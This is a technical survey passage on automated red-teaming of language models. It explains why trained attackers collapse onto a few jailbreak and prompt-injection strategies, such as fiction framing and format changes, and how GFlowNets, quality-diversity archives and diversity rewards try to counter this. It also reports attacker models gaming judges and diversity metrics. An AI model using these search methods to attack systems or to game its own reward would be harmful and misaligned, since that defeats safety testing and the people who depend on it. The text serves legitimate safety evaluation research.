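Diversity rose early in training before it fell. It reached 1.41 times its original level after one update in the first run and 1.66 times after two updates in the second, and no run dropped below 0.75 times the original level until at least the tenth update. A tester who stopped after two updates could have concluded that training makes an attacker more varied.

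The stopping point also makes the final figures less certain. Tava ended the experiment after 12 rounds partly because of the budget, but had already seen all three runs fall below 0.75, the threshold set in advance for reduced diversity. Diversity sometimes recovered between checkpoints, in one case from 0.66 to 0.83, so stopping at a low point could exaggerate the loss. The downward trend is less affected, since it ran through most of the 24 checkpoints.

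Part of the loss of diversity may come from attacks getting longer. Attacks roughly doubled in length in two runs, and longer texts tended to have more similar meanings even before training. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, the runs retained 68% to 72% of their diversity.

The tests had the same form before and after training, so their form cannot explain the decline. But Tava used only one reward and always trained the target as well, so the experiment does not show how much diversity another reward or a fixed target would have preserved.

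Tava set out to reproduce a finding from *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), in which Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues also tested whether the attacker narrowed because its word choices became too predictable. They trained one attacker normally, gave a second a bonus for less predictable wording, and adjusted a third's updates to keep predictability steady. The bonus raised diversity from 0.30 to 0.34 but cut the success rate from 84% to 73%, and the adjusted updates changed neither. All three attackers still mostly presented the request as part of a story or a professional exercise.

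Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the reward causes the narrowing, because the attacker earns nothing extra for finding another strategy once one works. But their reward also favoured attacks that followed the strategy in the attacker's instructions, which could also explain the narrowing. Tava removed the strategy from the instructions and dropped that part of the reward, and diversity still fell.

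### How a reward magnifies an uneven start

Which strategy takes over can depend on how often the attacker used each one before training, as well as on the reward for success. Consider a simple attacker that stores one preference number for each strategy. Before training, 20% of its attacks use fiction, 10% use translation, and the rest use other strategies. Fiction and translation always work, and everything else always fails. Each update raises the preference for a successful strategy in proportion to how often the attacker uses it, so fiction gains faster even though translation works just as well. By the time 93% of attacks succeed, 80% use fiction and 13% use translation, so the ratio between them has grown from 2:1 to about 6:1. If translation had started out more common than fiction, it would have become the dominant strategy instead.

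How often the attacker uses each strategy at the start depends on the encoding and the attacker model, and the reward magnifies those initial differences. The search can also miss a rare strategy altogether, because a strategy has to appear in an attack before it can earn a reward. A strategy that the attacker uses 1% of the time has only about a 15% chance of appearing in a group of 16 attacks.

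Real training is less orderly than this. In Tava's runs, 13 of the untrained attacker's 20 successes asked for the content in another format, such as a translation or a summary, and none used a hypothetical or fictional setting. By the last three updates, 63% of successes used such a setting and only 16% changed the format. Perhaps fiction worked better after the attacker had more training in using it. Or the target, which trained on the attacks that had succeeded against it, may have learned to refuse format changes first.

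### Habits, examples and judges

The studies by Tava and by Bullwinkel and colleagues used different targets, rewards and judges, but the attackers in both came to rely heavily on fiction. Tava's attacker and the ones in the wording experiment all started from Qwen2.5-14B, so that model's tendencies could explain this. Fiction may also work well against both targets. Training a different attacker model against the same targets would help decide between these explanations.

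Starting examples can narrow a search or widen it. When AutoPI rewrote a single injection, the successful rewrites nearly always reused some of that injection's techniques. Beutel and colleagues started from varied examples, and rewarding attacks for staying close to those examples increased diversity more than testing success separately for each goal did.

The judge affects both what the search learns and what it reports. When Beutel and colleagues scored replies by whether they met the specific goal, one attacker's success rate fell from 96% to zero. It had learned to trigger the moderation system while ignoring the goals. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues warn that an attacker trained with a content-safety judge might learn only to draw out profanity, even if the judge can recognise many other harms.

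Gautam and colleagues found a large error of this kind before they ran AutoRISE. They checked their three-model judge against 1,100 replies that people had labelled. With a widely used set of instructions, only 66.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful on average, because it also flagged replies that discussed a harmful topic without giving real help. New instructions raised the figure to 91.3%. With the original instructions, AutoRISE might have specialised in getting targets to discuss dangerous subjects harmlessly.

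### When the target really has one weakness

A report that lists few types of attack can also be an accurate description of the target. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, searched for prompt injections against an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. Twenty independent searches found four types of attack, and 100 searches found many more successful attacks but no new type. When a keyword filter protected the agent, the searches found only attacks that made the agent write files, regardless of the number of searches. The filter let these attacks through and blocked most others, so a report that listed only this type would have described the filtered agent fairly well.

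The limit of four types in the unfiltered agent is harder to interpret. The agent may have had only four kinds of weakness, or the searches may have shared prompts and detection rules that could not reveal a fifth. More runs of the same search cannot show which explanation is right.

PIMiner's library suggests that targets account for some of the concentration. Wang and colleagues report that two of the seven strategies PIMiner learned supplied about 80% of the stored examples. The mix differed considerably between targets, and PIMiner developed several of the rarer strategies against just one target. But a search can miss some of a target's weaknesses. AutoPI's sweep and CtH attacked the same target, so the target alone cannot explain CtH's narrower results.

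OpenAI widened the range of an attacker's strategies by changing the defenders it trained against. In preliminary experiments for *GPT-Red*, attackers trained against one defender often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Training against many defenders countered this, especially when the defenders resisted different kinds of attack. A strategy that beats one defender may fail against the next, so the attacker does better by probing each one for its weakness.

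OpenAI trained an attacker against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks that had worked on one model against the other eight. These attacks often failed, which OpenAI takes as evidence that the attacker had learned varied strategies. It is weaker evidence that the attacks on any one model were varied, because an attacker with a single, different strategy for each model could produce the same result. *GPT-Red* gives no diversity scores comparing training on one defender with training on many.

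*TriPlay-RL* (2026), which describes another self-play system, does report diversity scores. Its attacker scored 0.588 with both iterative training and a penalty for similar attacks, 0.514 without the penalty, and 0.156 without iterative training. In that system, iterative training affected diversity far more than the penalty did.

GPT-Red's threat model narrows the search, and adding more defenders cannot correct this. The attacker may edit one tool response, such as a search result, or a small set of unprivileged files, usually at a place chosen in advance. These rules are part of the encoding, so the search cannot find a failure that occurs only when an email and a web page both contain planted text. OpenAI chose the rules to match what a real attacker could do, which is a good reason to leave out many tests, but some real attackers may control more than one source.

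### An experiment that crosses the causes

To separate these causes, researchers would need to test them in combination. They could use two encodings, one where the program picks a technique from a list and a model writes the attack, and one where the model writes freely. They would run each encoding with two rewards, one for success alone and one that adds a bonus for rare strategies, as in *CoFiBreak* (2026). Repeating this with two attacker models gives eight combinations.

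Every combination would need the same target, judge, starting examples and computing budget, and several runs with different random seeds. A labeler who doesn't know which combination produced each attack would classify the successful ones, using categories that neither encoding was built on. If the categories came from the list, the list would have an advantage, as AutoPI did on PIAtlas.

Let C be the number of failure classes found in a combination, averaged over its seeds. The average effect of the encoding is

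¼ Σ [C(list, r, a) − C(free text, r, a)],

where the sum covers both rewards r and both attackers a. Each difference compares two searches that have the same reward and start from the same attacker model.

The average can hide large variation. The invented results below cover 20 failure classes and are averaged over the two attackers.

| Encoding | Reward for success only | Bonus for rare strategies |
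|---|---|---|
| List of techniques | 12 | 14 |
| Free text | 5 | 13 |

Switching from free text to the list adds seven classes under the plain reward but only one with the bonus, an average of four. Adding the bonus gains eight classes for free text and two for the list. A study that changed only the encoding might therefore report a gain of seven, and one that changed only the reward might report a gain of eight, although making both changes gains only nine. When causes interact like this, no fixed percentage of the narrowing is due to the encoding. If a success-only reward magnifies an uneven start, as in the simple model above, the encoding should matter most when nothing else in the search promotes variety.

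Comparing search settings requires repeated seeds. Bhatt and colleagues compared two rules for deciding whether their search had already seen a situation, using five seeds for each. One rule averaged 1.8 security alerts per run and the other 4.6, but the second average included one run with 16 alerts, and the difference between the averages is about the size of its standard error. A researcher who used only the seed that produced 16 alerts would have seen a large improvement.

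### Separating the encoding from what the attacker learns

When an attacker model writes freely, its weights are part of the implicit encoding, so every training update changes the encoding. To compare encodings, researchers have to decide which parts to treat as fixed. A workable choice is to define the encoding as the list, the instructions, the length limit and the places where the attacker may write, and to treat everything that training changes as the attacker's learned policy.

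The contrast above then measures the whole effect of choosing an encoding, including what the attacker learns because of it. For example, the list might lead an attacker to try a technique it would rarely have written by itself. If the technique earns a reward, the attacker could learn to use it even without the list. Researchers could check for this by taking the list away from attackers trained with it and giving it to attackers trained without it. If the first group still finds as many failure classes, those attackers have learned what the list contributed.

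The encoding can be hard to separate from the attacker and the reward, even before training starts. In *There are Levels to It*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025) split the attacker into one part that chooses a guide, such as a persona to adopt, and another that writes the message. In one version, people wrote ten guides and the attacker learned how often to use each. In another, a model wrote the guides, so training could change both the options and how the attacker chose between them. Belaire and colleagues found that guides helped prevent the attacker from collapsing onto one kind of output. But the part that wrote the messages was also rewarded for staying close to its guide, so the benefit may have come from the guides, the reward or both.

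The same restriction can be built into the encoding or the reward. For example, a program can enforce a length limit by cutting off every message at the limit or by giving longer messages no reward. Cutting messages off makes longer ones impossible, whereas withholding the reward only teaches the attacker to avoid them. GPT-Red's training uses both methods. OpenAI usually fixes where the attack is placed and gives no reward for attacks that break the other rules.

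No published study appears to have run the full crossed experiment. Gautam and colleagues came closest to isolating the encoding's effect by varying only the edits that AutoRISE's agent could make. Their score gave success a weight of 60%, and diversity, novelty, coverage of harm categories and coverage of targets 10% each. Diversity still levelled off at about 0.40 when the agent could add templates but not rewrite the program, however many templates it added. This is some of the best evidence that an encoding can limit variety even when the reward favours it, although it comes from a single target.

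Other studies cover different parts of the design. Padmakumar and colleagues trained attackers against three targets with two choices of judge, but reported only the attacker with the highest success rate for each target. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) varies the settings within one family of attacks and keeps the rest of the set-up fixed, but it measures success, not coverage.

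Bhatt and colleagues changed both the reward and the rule for recognising familiar situations. With one seed, their basic search raised 2 alerts, the finer rule alone raised 16, extra rewards alone raised 18, and the two together raised 1. These counts are weak evidence of a strong interaction, because changing only the seed could move the count from 0 to 16, and between 70% and 90% of alerts were false alarms.

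The full experiment would be large but feasible. Eight combinations with five seeds each make 40 runs. Each of Tava's runs generated 36,864 training attacks, so 40 runs of that size would generate about 1.5 million. Each of Tava's jobs used a single GPU.

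## Can reweighting or a new encoding remove the skew?

If such an experiment showed that the encoding caused the narrow findings, a tester could merge the codes that produce the same test, discard most copies of the common tests, design a more even encoding, or divide the budget among several encodings. These fixes are easy in the example with 4,096 codes and 16 driving tests, because anyone can count the codes for each test, but they are much harder for attacks in free text.

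### Merging duplicate codes

Suppose the code for a driving scene lists two other road users, each a lorry or a bicycle, and the order of the list doesn't affect the scene. The scene with one of each has two codes and the other two scenes have one each, so a program that picks both entries at random produces the mixed scene half the time. Listing the entries in alphabetical order gives each scene one standard code.

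Sorting the lists after drawing them doesn't remove the skew. The mixed scene still comes up half the time, because sorting adds the probabilities of its two lists. If the program instead discards every list that is out of order, each scene makes up a third of the lists it keeps. Sorting does let the program recognise and skip a scene it has already run.

Duplicates also disrupt crossover, as when combining two codes for a rainy scene produced dry scenes. A common remedy, called normalisation, rewrites one parent in the form closest to the other before combining them. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2009) analyse it in *Mathematical Interpretation between Genotype and Phenotype Spaces and Induced Geometric Crossovers*. In effect, the search then treats all the codes for a test as a single point, so it has a smaller space to cover. Klemm and colleagues point out that the duplicates in many standard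 problems come from simple symmetries. A round trip can start at any city, for example, so fixing the first city removes those duplicates.

For text, the standard form is the token sequence that the model's own tokenizer produces. A program can recognise it by converting the tokens to text and back and checking that they are unchanged, as some GCG set-ups already do. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this check to a model's output and discards everything non-standard. If a share Z of the outputs is standard, getting one takes 1/Z draws on average. The method preserves the relative probabilities of standard sequences, so if one was a thousand times as likely as another, it remains so.

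Merging codes is safe only if the target responds to them in the same way. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) compares models' outputs on different token sequences for the same text. A tester who merged those sequences would miss any failure that only an unusual sequence triggers. People who run an open-weight model can choose which token sequence it receives, although people who type into a chatbot cannot.

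### Discarding most copies of the common tests

If a test has n codes, the program can keep it with probability 1/n each time it comes up. In the 4,096-code example, the chance of drawing and keeping any given test is then

(n / 4,096) × (1 / n) = 1 / 4,096.

All 16 tests are now equally likely, but the program keeps only 16 draws in 4,096, or one in 256.

This takes little computing time if the program can determine which test a code produces before it runs the target. Here it can read the four features directly from the code, so it can discard 255 codes in a fraction of a second and simulate only the one it keeps. But if the tester wants to even out the kinds of driving error, such as late braking or drifting, the program must run each simulation to find out which kind occurs. With the same skew, each result it keeps would take 256 simulations, or more than four hours at a minute each.

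Discarding results at that stage cannot help find failures, because the program has already run the discarded tests. The tester can instead keep all the results and weight them. Giving each failure a weight of 256/n and dividing the total by the number of draws gives the true share of failing tests on average over many searches, but any single search can still be badly wrong. If only the clear, empty road fails, the true share is 1 in 16, or 6.25%. With 1,000 draws, the estimate is zero 78% of the time, and it is 25.6% if the failure turns up once.

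### One even encoding or several uneven ones

A better encoding avoids the waste. If each feature depends on a majority vote of its three bits, or on a single bit, every test has the same share of the codes. But to build one, the designer has to know which features matter and how the codes produce them. Learned encodings are harder to make even, and RILaST's most successful one was deliberately uneven.

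A tester who cannot build an even encoding can combine encodings with different biases. For instance, a second encoding could include a feature only if all three of its bits are 1, rather than if any of them is. The empty road would then have 2,401 codes and the most crowded scene only one. The table compares the options when exactly one of the 16 tests fails and the tester can run at most 100 simulations.

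| Method | Chance of finding the failure, averaged over the 16 tests | Chance if the failure is the hardest test to find |
|---|---|---|
| Original encoding | 62% | 2.4% |
| Original encoding, discarding surplus copies before simulation | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Even encoding | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Original and opposite encodings, 50 simulations each | 88% | 70% |

The pair does worse than an even encoding, but the tester can use it without counting codes. Splitting random draws evenly among k encodings also limits the damage from a bad choice, because reaching a given chance of finding a failure takes at most about k times as many draws as with the best encoding alone. A search that learns from its results could need more than that, because it has less time to learn in each encoding.

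A second encoding may also express tests that the first cannot. AutoPI's sweep was the widest of the prompt-injection searches, but it missed three techniques that appeared in other attackers' successful attacks. This is an optimistic estimate of the benefit of splitting one budget between encodings, because each attacker had a full budget.

### Counting codes for free text

When a model writes attacks freely, nobody can list all the wordings of one attack, and some wordings are far more likely than others. The tester needs the total probability of the failure class and can estimate it in three rough ways.

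If an attacker model has open weights, the probability of each text it writes can be calculated by multiplying the token probabilities. Weighting texts by the inverse of this probability removes the skew between individual texts, but it can badly distort the balance between techniques. Suppose an attacker uses technique A in one stock sentence, with probability 1%, and technique B in 10,000 wordings, each with probability 0.0001%. The two techniques come up equally often, but after weighting, B would count 10,000 times as much as A.

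Another approach is to group paraphrases by meaning and count each group once. The number of groups then depends on how similar two texts must be to share a group, and this grouping may combine attacks on the same subject that use different techniques.

The third approach is to sample repeatedly and count how often each class appears. If a class has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each draw, a tester needs around a million draws to estimate its frequency to within about 10%. A class that never appears gets no estimate, so none of these methods can correct for an attack the model has yet to produce.

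### Sampling in proportion to a reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, build the correction into training. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, introduced them for problems such as drug design, where a laboratory wants a varied batch of promising molecules because the computed scores are only a rough guide to real experiments. If R(x) is the reward for an object x and Z is the sum of all the rewards, the aim is to produce x with probability

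P(x) = R(x) / Z.

An attack with a reward of 0.9 should then come up three times as often as one with a reward of 0.3. Two equally successful attacks should come up equally often, even if the attacker strongly preferred one of them before training. Ordinary reinforcement learning can magnify that preference.

The difficulty is that a program builds each object in steps, and several sequences of steps can lead to the same object. Bengio and colleagues proved that a method that treats every sequence as a separate object produces x with probability

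P(x) = n(x) · R(x) / Σ n(x′) · R(x′),

where n(x) is the number of sequences that lead to x and the sum covers all objects. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, give an example with three molecules, one of which the program can build in two different orders. If all three have the same reward, that molecule comes up 50% of the time and the others 25% each. The distortion can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

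A GFlowNet corrects this by assigning each step a flow, like water through a pipe. The flow into every unfinished object must equal the flow out of it, and the total flow into each finished object must equal its reward. The molecule with two routes has the same reward as the others, so its routes split the flow that another molecule would receive through one. If the program chooses each step in proportion to its flow, it builds each molecule a third of the time. Deleu and colleagues show that correcting the reward has the same effect. Their correction multiplies the reward for each route by the probability of retracing that route backwards from the finished object. With two equally likely routes, each gets half the reward, much as the inverse-count method keeps half the copies of a test with two codes.

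### Symmetrical objects

Symmetry can create duplicates within a single step. *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* (2024) describes a graph, a set of nodes joined by links, in which attaching a new node to any of three existing nodes gives the same result. Standard training counts these as three different steps and makes the flow three times too large. The paper corrects this by finding all the equivalent steps and adding up their probabilities, which requires extra computation at every step.

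*Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2025) needs only one correction, at the end. For graphs built node by node, it multiplies the reward by the graph's number of symmetries, meaning the ways to renumber the nodes without changing which numbers are linked. A three-node chain has three numbered versions, since any of the three numbers can be in the middle, but a triangle has only one. A program that draws evenly from these four versions produces a chain 75% of the time. The chain has two symmetries and the triangle has six, so multiplying by the symmetries makes the two shapes equally likely.

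Kim and colleagues tested this on the 112 possible connected graphs with six nodes, giving each a reward of 1, so the total reward Z should have been 112. The corrected program learned exactly that value. The uncorrected one learned 26,706, close to the number of versions of these graphs when their nodes are numbered. A six-node chain has 360 numbered versions and a fully linked graph has one, so the uncorrected program favours the chain over the fully linked graph by 360 to 1.

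The bias can reverse when the program builds objects from larger pieces. A symmetrical piece has several equivalent places to attach the next one, so the program has extra ways to choose the symmetrical piece. Among 5,000 molecules, an uncorrected GFlowNet used one ring-shaped fragment 5,220 times, and a corrected one used it 1,042 times. The overall diversity score barely changed, from 0.877 to 0.879, so a tester who looked only at that score would have missed the fivefold excess.

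### GFlowNets as attackers

These corrections do not directly help an attacker that writes text from left to right, because there is only one route to each token sequence. The duplicates here are different token sequences that produce the same text, and different texts that use the same technique. Techniques that can be worded in many ways would therefore still dominate. If every working text earns the same reward, a perfectly trained GFlowNet would produce each one equally often, so it would use a technique with 10,000 working texts 10,000 times as often as a technique with one.

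Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, applied GFlowNets to red-teaming. Against Gemma-2b-it, only 11.6% of their attacker's prompts drew a toxic reply. They collected the prompts that had scored well during training and retrained the original attacker on them, giving each the same weight. This raised the rate to 85.2%. An attacker trained with ordinary reinforcement learning reached 98.5%, but its prompts were almost identical, and none of them worked on Llama-2-7b-chat, where 27.4% of the retrained GFlowNet attacker's prompts succeeded.

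*Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026) used the same two stages against Gemma3-4b. The success rate per prompt rose from 8% to 79%, and the average similarity between prompts fell from 0.62 to 0.54. The baseline attacker had only learned to imitate example attacks, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the GFlowNet from that of the retraining.

The reward that Lee and colleagues used also preserves some of the original skew. To discourage gibberish, it multiplies a toxicity score by the prompt's likelihood under the original attacker model. Among equally toxic prompts, the attacker should therefore still favour those the original model was more likely to write. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) replaced this likelihood factor with a cutoff that gives no reward to prompts containing very unlikely tokens. The number of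 distinct successful attacks rose from 14 to 67 with the standard training method and from 20 to 108 with their own. With neither the likelihood factor nor the cutoff, the attackers found no successful attacks, because they learned to exploit the judge's scores for gibberish.

Their own method avoids estimating Z, a common source of unstable training. It compares two prompts at a time and trains the attacker so that the ratio of their probabilities matches the ratio of their rewards, which cancels Z out. The full system found 134 distinct attacks in 1,024 prompts, compared with about 18 for an earlier GFlowNet, and both had success rates above 90%. These counts depend on how similar two prompts must be to count as one attack. Finding more distinct attacks also does not show that each comes up in proportion to its reward.

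Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, found that a GFlowNet attacker's prompts can look varied when measured by average distance in meaning, yet fall mostly into a few categories of harm. After each round of attacker training, they trained the target to refuse the attacks found so far and restarted the attacker from its original state. The resulting attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a copy of the target trained to refuse an ordinary GFlowNet's attacks. The ordinary GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against a copy trained to refuse the new method's attacks. Both methods used the same number of reward queries, and the rounds added about 6% to the training time.

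This is indirect evidence for dividing a budget among searches. But the restarted attackers all used the same encoding, and they probably moved to new attacks in large part because the target changed between rounds.

Reweighting cannot recover a test that the search has no way to encode, because a probability of zero stays zero under any weight. Kwon and colleagues prove that their method has the right optimum, but the proof assumes that the attacker can produce every prompt. A language model usually meets this assumption formally, because it gives every token some probability, but training will almost certainly never encounter a prompt with a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Their attacker also writes a single prompt at a time, so the search cannot encode a failure that requires a conversation.

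### What should be even?

Even a perfect correction depends on how the tester describes the tests. Suppose a pedestrian crosses a road 6 metres wide at between 1 and 3 metres per second, and the car fails only when the pedestrian is faster than 2.5 metres per second. The tester can describe the same crossings by speed or by crossing time, which ranges from 2 to 6 seconds. If the program draws the speed evenly, each draw has a 25% chance of producing the failure. If it draws the crossing time evenly, the chance is 10%, because pedestrians that fast cross in 2 to 2.4 seconds.

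The same choice arises with attacks. A program can make texts, techniques or consequences equally common, but evening out one will usually leave the others uneven. An archive, which stores the best test found in each category, also depends on someone's choice of categories. A developer who wants to repair a filter might spread the tests evenly over techniques, while one deciding which tools an agent may use would probably care more about consequences.

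## Do category grids and diversity rewards even out the coverage?

An archive that keeps the best test in each category can even out a search without anyone counting codes, because the program builds new tests from every category. Another approach uses no categories but rewards the attacker for tests that differ from its other tests. Both can widen a search, but only in the respects that the categories or the reward measure.

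### The MAP-Elites algorithm

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the algorithm behind most archives of this kind. The user chooses a score and a few axes, then divides each axis into categories or intervals. For a robot, the score might be speed and the axes height and weight. Each combination of categories is a cell. The program then does the following:

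1. It draws some random codes, runs the tests and puts each one in its cell.
2. It picks a filled cell at random and copies the code stored there.
3. It changes the copy by mutation or crossover.
4. It runs the new test and measures its score and its place on each axis.
5. It stores the new test if the matching cell is empty or holds a test with a lower score, and otherwise discards it.
6. It goes back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

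Because step 2 picks evenly among the cells, a category with thousands of codes supplies no more parents than a category with one. This makes a large difference in the earlier example with 4,096 codes, where only one code produces the clear, bright, empty road. Suppose the archive has a cell for each of the 16 scenes, all the others are full, and mutation flips one bit. The program finds the missing scene if it picks one of the four scenes with a single feature (4 chances in 15), if just one of that feature's three bits is 1 (3 in 7, if its seven codes are equally likely), and if it flips that bit (1 in 12). The chance is

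4/15 × 3/7 × 1/12 = 1/105

per test, compared with 1/4,096 for a random draw.

The archive works this well because its axes are the features that matter. If the axes were only rain and darkness, 64 codes would belong in the clear, bright cell, and all but one of them would include traffic, a pedestrian or both. The program would probably fill that cell long before it tried the empty road.

### Rainbow Teaming

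*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied the algorithm to red-teaming language models. Its grid crossed ten risk categories, such as criminal planning, with ten attack styles, such as role play. In each round, the program picks a stored prompt and a cell to aim for, favouring cells whose attacks are still weak. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the cell's category and then its style. A judge model compares the target model's replies to the new prompt and to the cell's current one, and the program keeps the prompt that drew the more unsafe reply. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts drew unsafe replies from Llama 2-chat 7B, a 2023 model.

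Choosing the cell in advance stops the rewriting model from skipping whole categories. However, the program files each prompt under the intended labels without checking that they fit, and one prompt can suit many cells. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore discarded rewrites that were too similar to the prompt they came from. Without this filter, the success rate per prompt rose to 99%, but self-BLEU, which measures how much wording the prompts share, rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search was reusing effective prompts across the grid. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) explains why this can happen in other fields too. The best solutions tend to have much in common, so an archive with widely spread behaviour can come from a small part of the code space.

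A cell can also contain many more failures than the one the archive stores. Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives, trained the target to refuse the prompts from 12 of them, and tested it on the other three. The attack success rate on those three archives fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the search again on the retrained model, 39% of the cells still ended up with successful attacks.

### Training attackers to fill the grid

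Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, used a grid to train attacker models. Fourteen risk categories and 11 attack styles gave 154 cells. They divided the styles among four attackers, all based on the small model GPT-2, and named a cell in the attacker's instructions at each training step. If c is the risk category, s the style, x the attack and y the target's reply, the reward is the average over replies of

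P(c | x, y) × P(s | x) × r(x, y).

Judge models estimate all three factors, and r is the probability that the reply is unsafe. An attack that works but belongs in another cell therefore receives little reward. Every 400 steps, the program reassigns the styles so that each attacker gets the ones it already tends to produce. It also stores strong attacks from every cell and trains on them again.

The table shows the share of cells that each method filled. GFlowNets are the attackers trained to produce prompts in proportion to their reward.

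| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNet | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Imitating example attacks, with the cell named | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Naming the cell while the attacker learned from examples was enough to match or beat the GFlowNet's coverage. The full method also outperforms the GFlowNet mostly by filling more cells. On Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness scores work out to an average of about 0.69 per filled cell for the full method and 0.70 for the GFlowNet.

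Wang and colleagues measured coverage with the same grid that guided their search, as with AutoPI and its taxonomy. When they had a new model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, relabel the styles, their method still had the highest total harmfulness on all three targets. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one judge's labeling, but the new judge used the same 11 styles. Wang and colleagues leave the effect of other taxonomies to future work.

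The grid also has no cells for much of what the encoding excludes. The attackers are instructed to write a one-line question without special characters, so a search could fill every cell without ever trying a conversation, a long document or an attack phrased as a statement.

### The grid as a second encoding

A search with an archive uses two mappings, one from codes to tests and another from tests to cells. The second has some of the same effects as the first. Many different tests can belong to one cell, and the program treats them as versions of the same thing.

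Suppose a red-teamer has found ten prompt injections that work on an office agent. Sorting them by technique and by where the agent read the text gives these counts:

| Technique | Email | Calendar | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| False authority | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| False deadline | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Translation | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The failures fill eight of the nine cells. Now the red-teamer sorts the same ten by what the agent did and what the user had asked for:

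| Agent's action | Summarise | Reply | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends private data | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Deletes a file | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Makes a payment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same ten failures fill only three cells on the second grid, so coverage drops from 89% to 33%. The choice of grid also affects which failures survive the search. An archive that stores one test per cell would keep eight of the ten failures on the first grid and three on the second. On the first grid, the injection that deletes a file might share a cell with one that sends private data, and the archive would drop whichever scored lower. A tester can avoid this loss by keeping a separate log of every failure. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest storing several prompts per cell.

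On a numerical axis, whether a failure counts as new depends on where the cell boundaries fall. If there is a boundary at 2 metres per second for a pedestrian's speed, collisions at 1.99 and 2.01 fill two cells, while collisions at 2.01 and 2.99 may share one. Smaller cells separate more failures but take more tests to fill.

Empty cells are harder to interpret. Mouret and Clune note that a cell may stay empty because no code produces a test that belongs there, or because the search did not find one that does. In red-teaming, a cell may also contain only tests that the target passed. That is some evidence of safety if the search made many attempts in that cell, but very little if it made only one.

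Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, therefore report two kinds of coverage. They searched for edits that make a solution to a maths problem wrong but raise its score from a grading model. For a grid of M cells,

visitation coverage = (cells with at least one valid test) / M,

exploit coverage = (cells with at least one confirmed failure) / M.

*Manifold of Failure* (2026) likewise separates the cells its search reached from those where the target's behaviour passed a failure threshold. The percentages for Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming are closer to the share of cells reached, because a cell counts as filled even if its best prompt has a low harmfulness score.

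The number of filled cells can also overstate how many different things the target did. *T-MAP* (2026) searched for attacks on tool-using agents with an eight-by-eight grid of risks and styles. On average across five environments, its final archive had fully successful attacks in about 37 of the 64 cells (57.8%), but these used only 21.8 distinct sequences of tool calls. A search modelled on Rainbow Teaming succeeded in about 21 cells with 12.8 distinct sequences. *T-MAP* cautions that archive coverage is not a definitive measure of diversity. The number of distinct tool sequences isn't either, because emailing a lunch menu and emailing a password can use the same tool.

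### How attackers exploit diversity rewards

A diversity reward needs no grid. In a simple form, each attack earns

reward = success + w × (1 − average similarity to other attacks),

where w sets the value of being different. One way to measure similarity is BLEU, which counts the short sequences of words that two texts share. Another compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the texts' meanings, by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way.

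In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested diversity rewards on RL-Hammer, an attacker that learns to write prompt injections by reinforcement learning. Without a diversity reward, each trained attacker tended to settle on one pattern, though the pattern could differ between random seeds. The table shows the results of adding rewards for low similarity.

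| Diversity reward | Shared wording (BLEU) | Embedding similarity | Similarity according to a judge model | Success on test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Embedding | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Judge model | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| BLEU and embedding | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

Each reward greatly improved the measure it was based on and barely reduced success. But when Wen and colleagues read the injections, they often found the same strategy with superficial changes. The attacker rewarded for low BLEU varied its capitalization and wording, while the one rewarded for distant embeddings put an irrelevant question before the same core injection.

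A simplified calculation shows why adding an irrelevant question increases the diversity reward. Suppose the injection contributes a vector a to the embedding, and each irrelevant question contributes a vector of equal length at right angles to a and to the other questions. Two bare copies of the injection have a cosine similarity of 1. With different questions in front, their embeddings are a + q₁ and a + q₂, and the similarity falls to 1/2. If the question vectors are twice as long as a, it falls to 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Real embedding models do not simply add the parts of a text, but the attacker only has to learn that padding increases the reward.

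A second automatic measure may not reveal that an attacker is padding one injection to make it look like many. The judge model gave the embedding-trained attacker's attacks a similarity of only 0.01, so it apparently rated the padded versions as different attacks. Measuring style diversity separately, as Beutel and colleagues did, may not help either if the padding also changes the apparent style. Wen and colleagues illustrate the problem with examples but do not count the strategies, so it is unclear how much real variety the rewards added.

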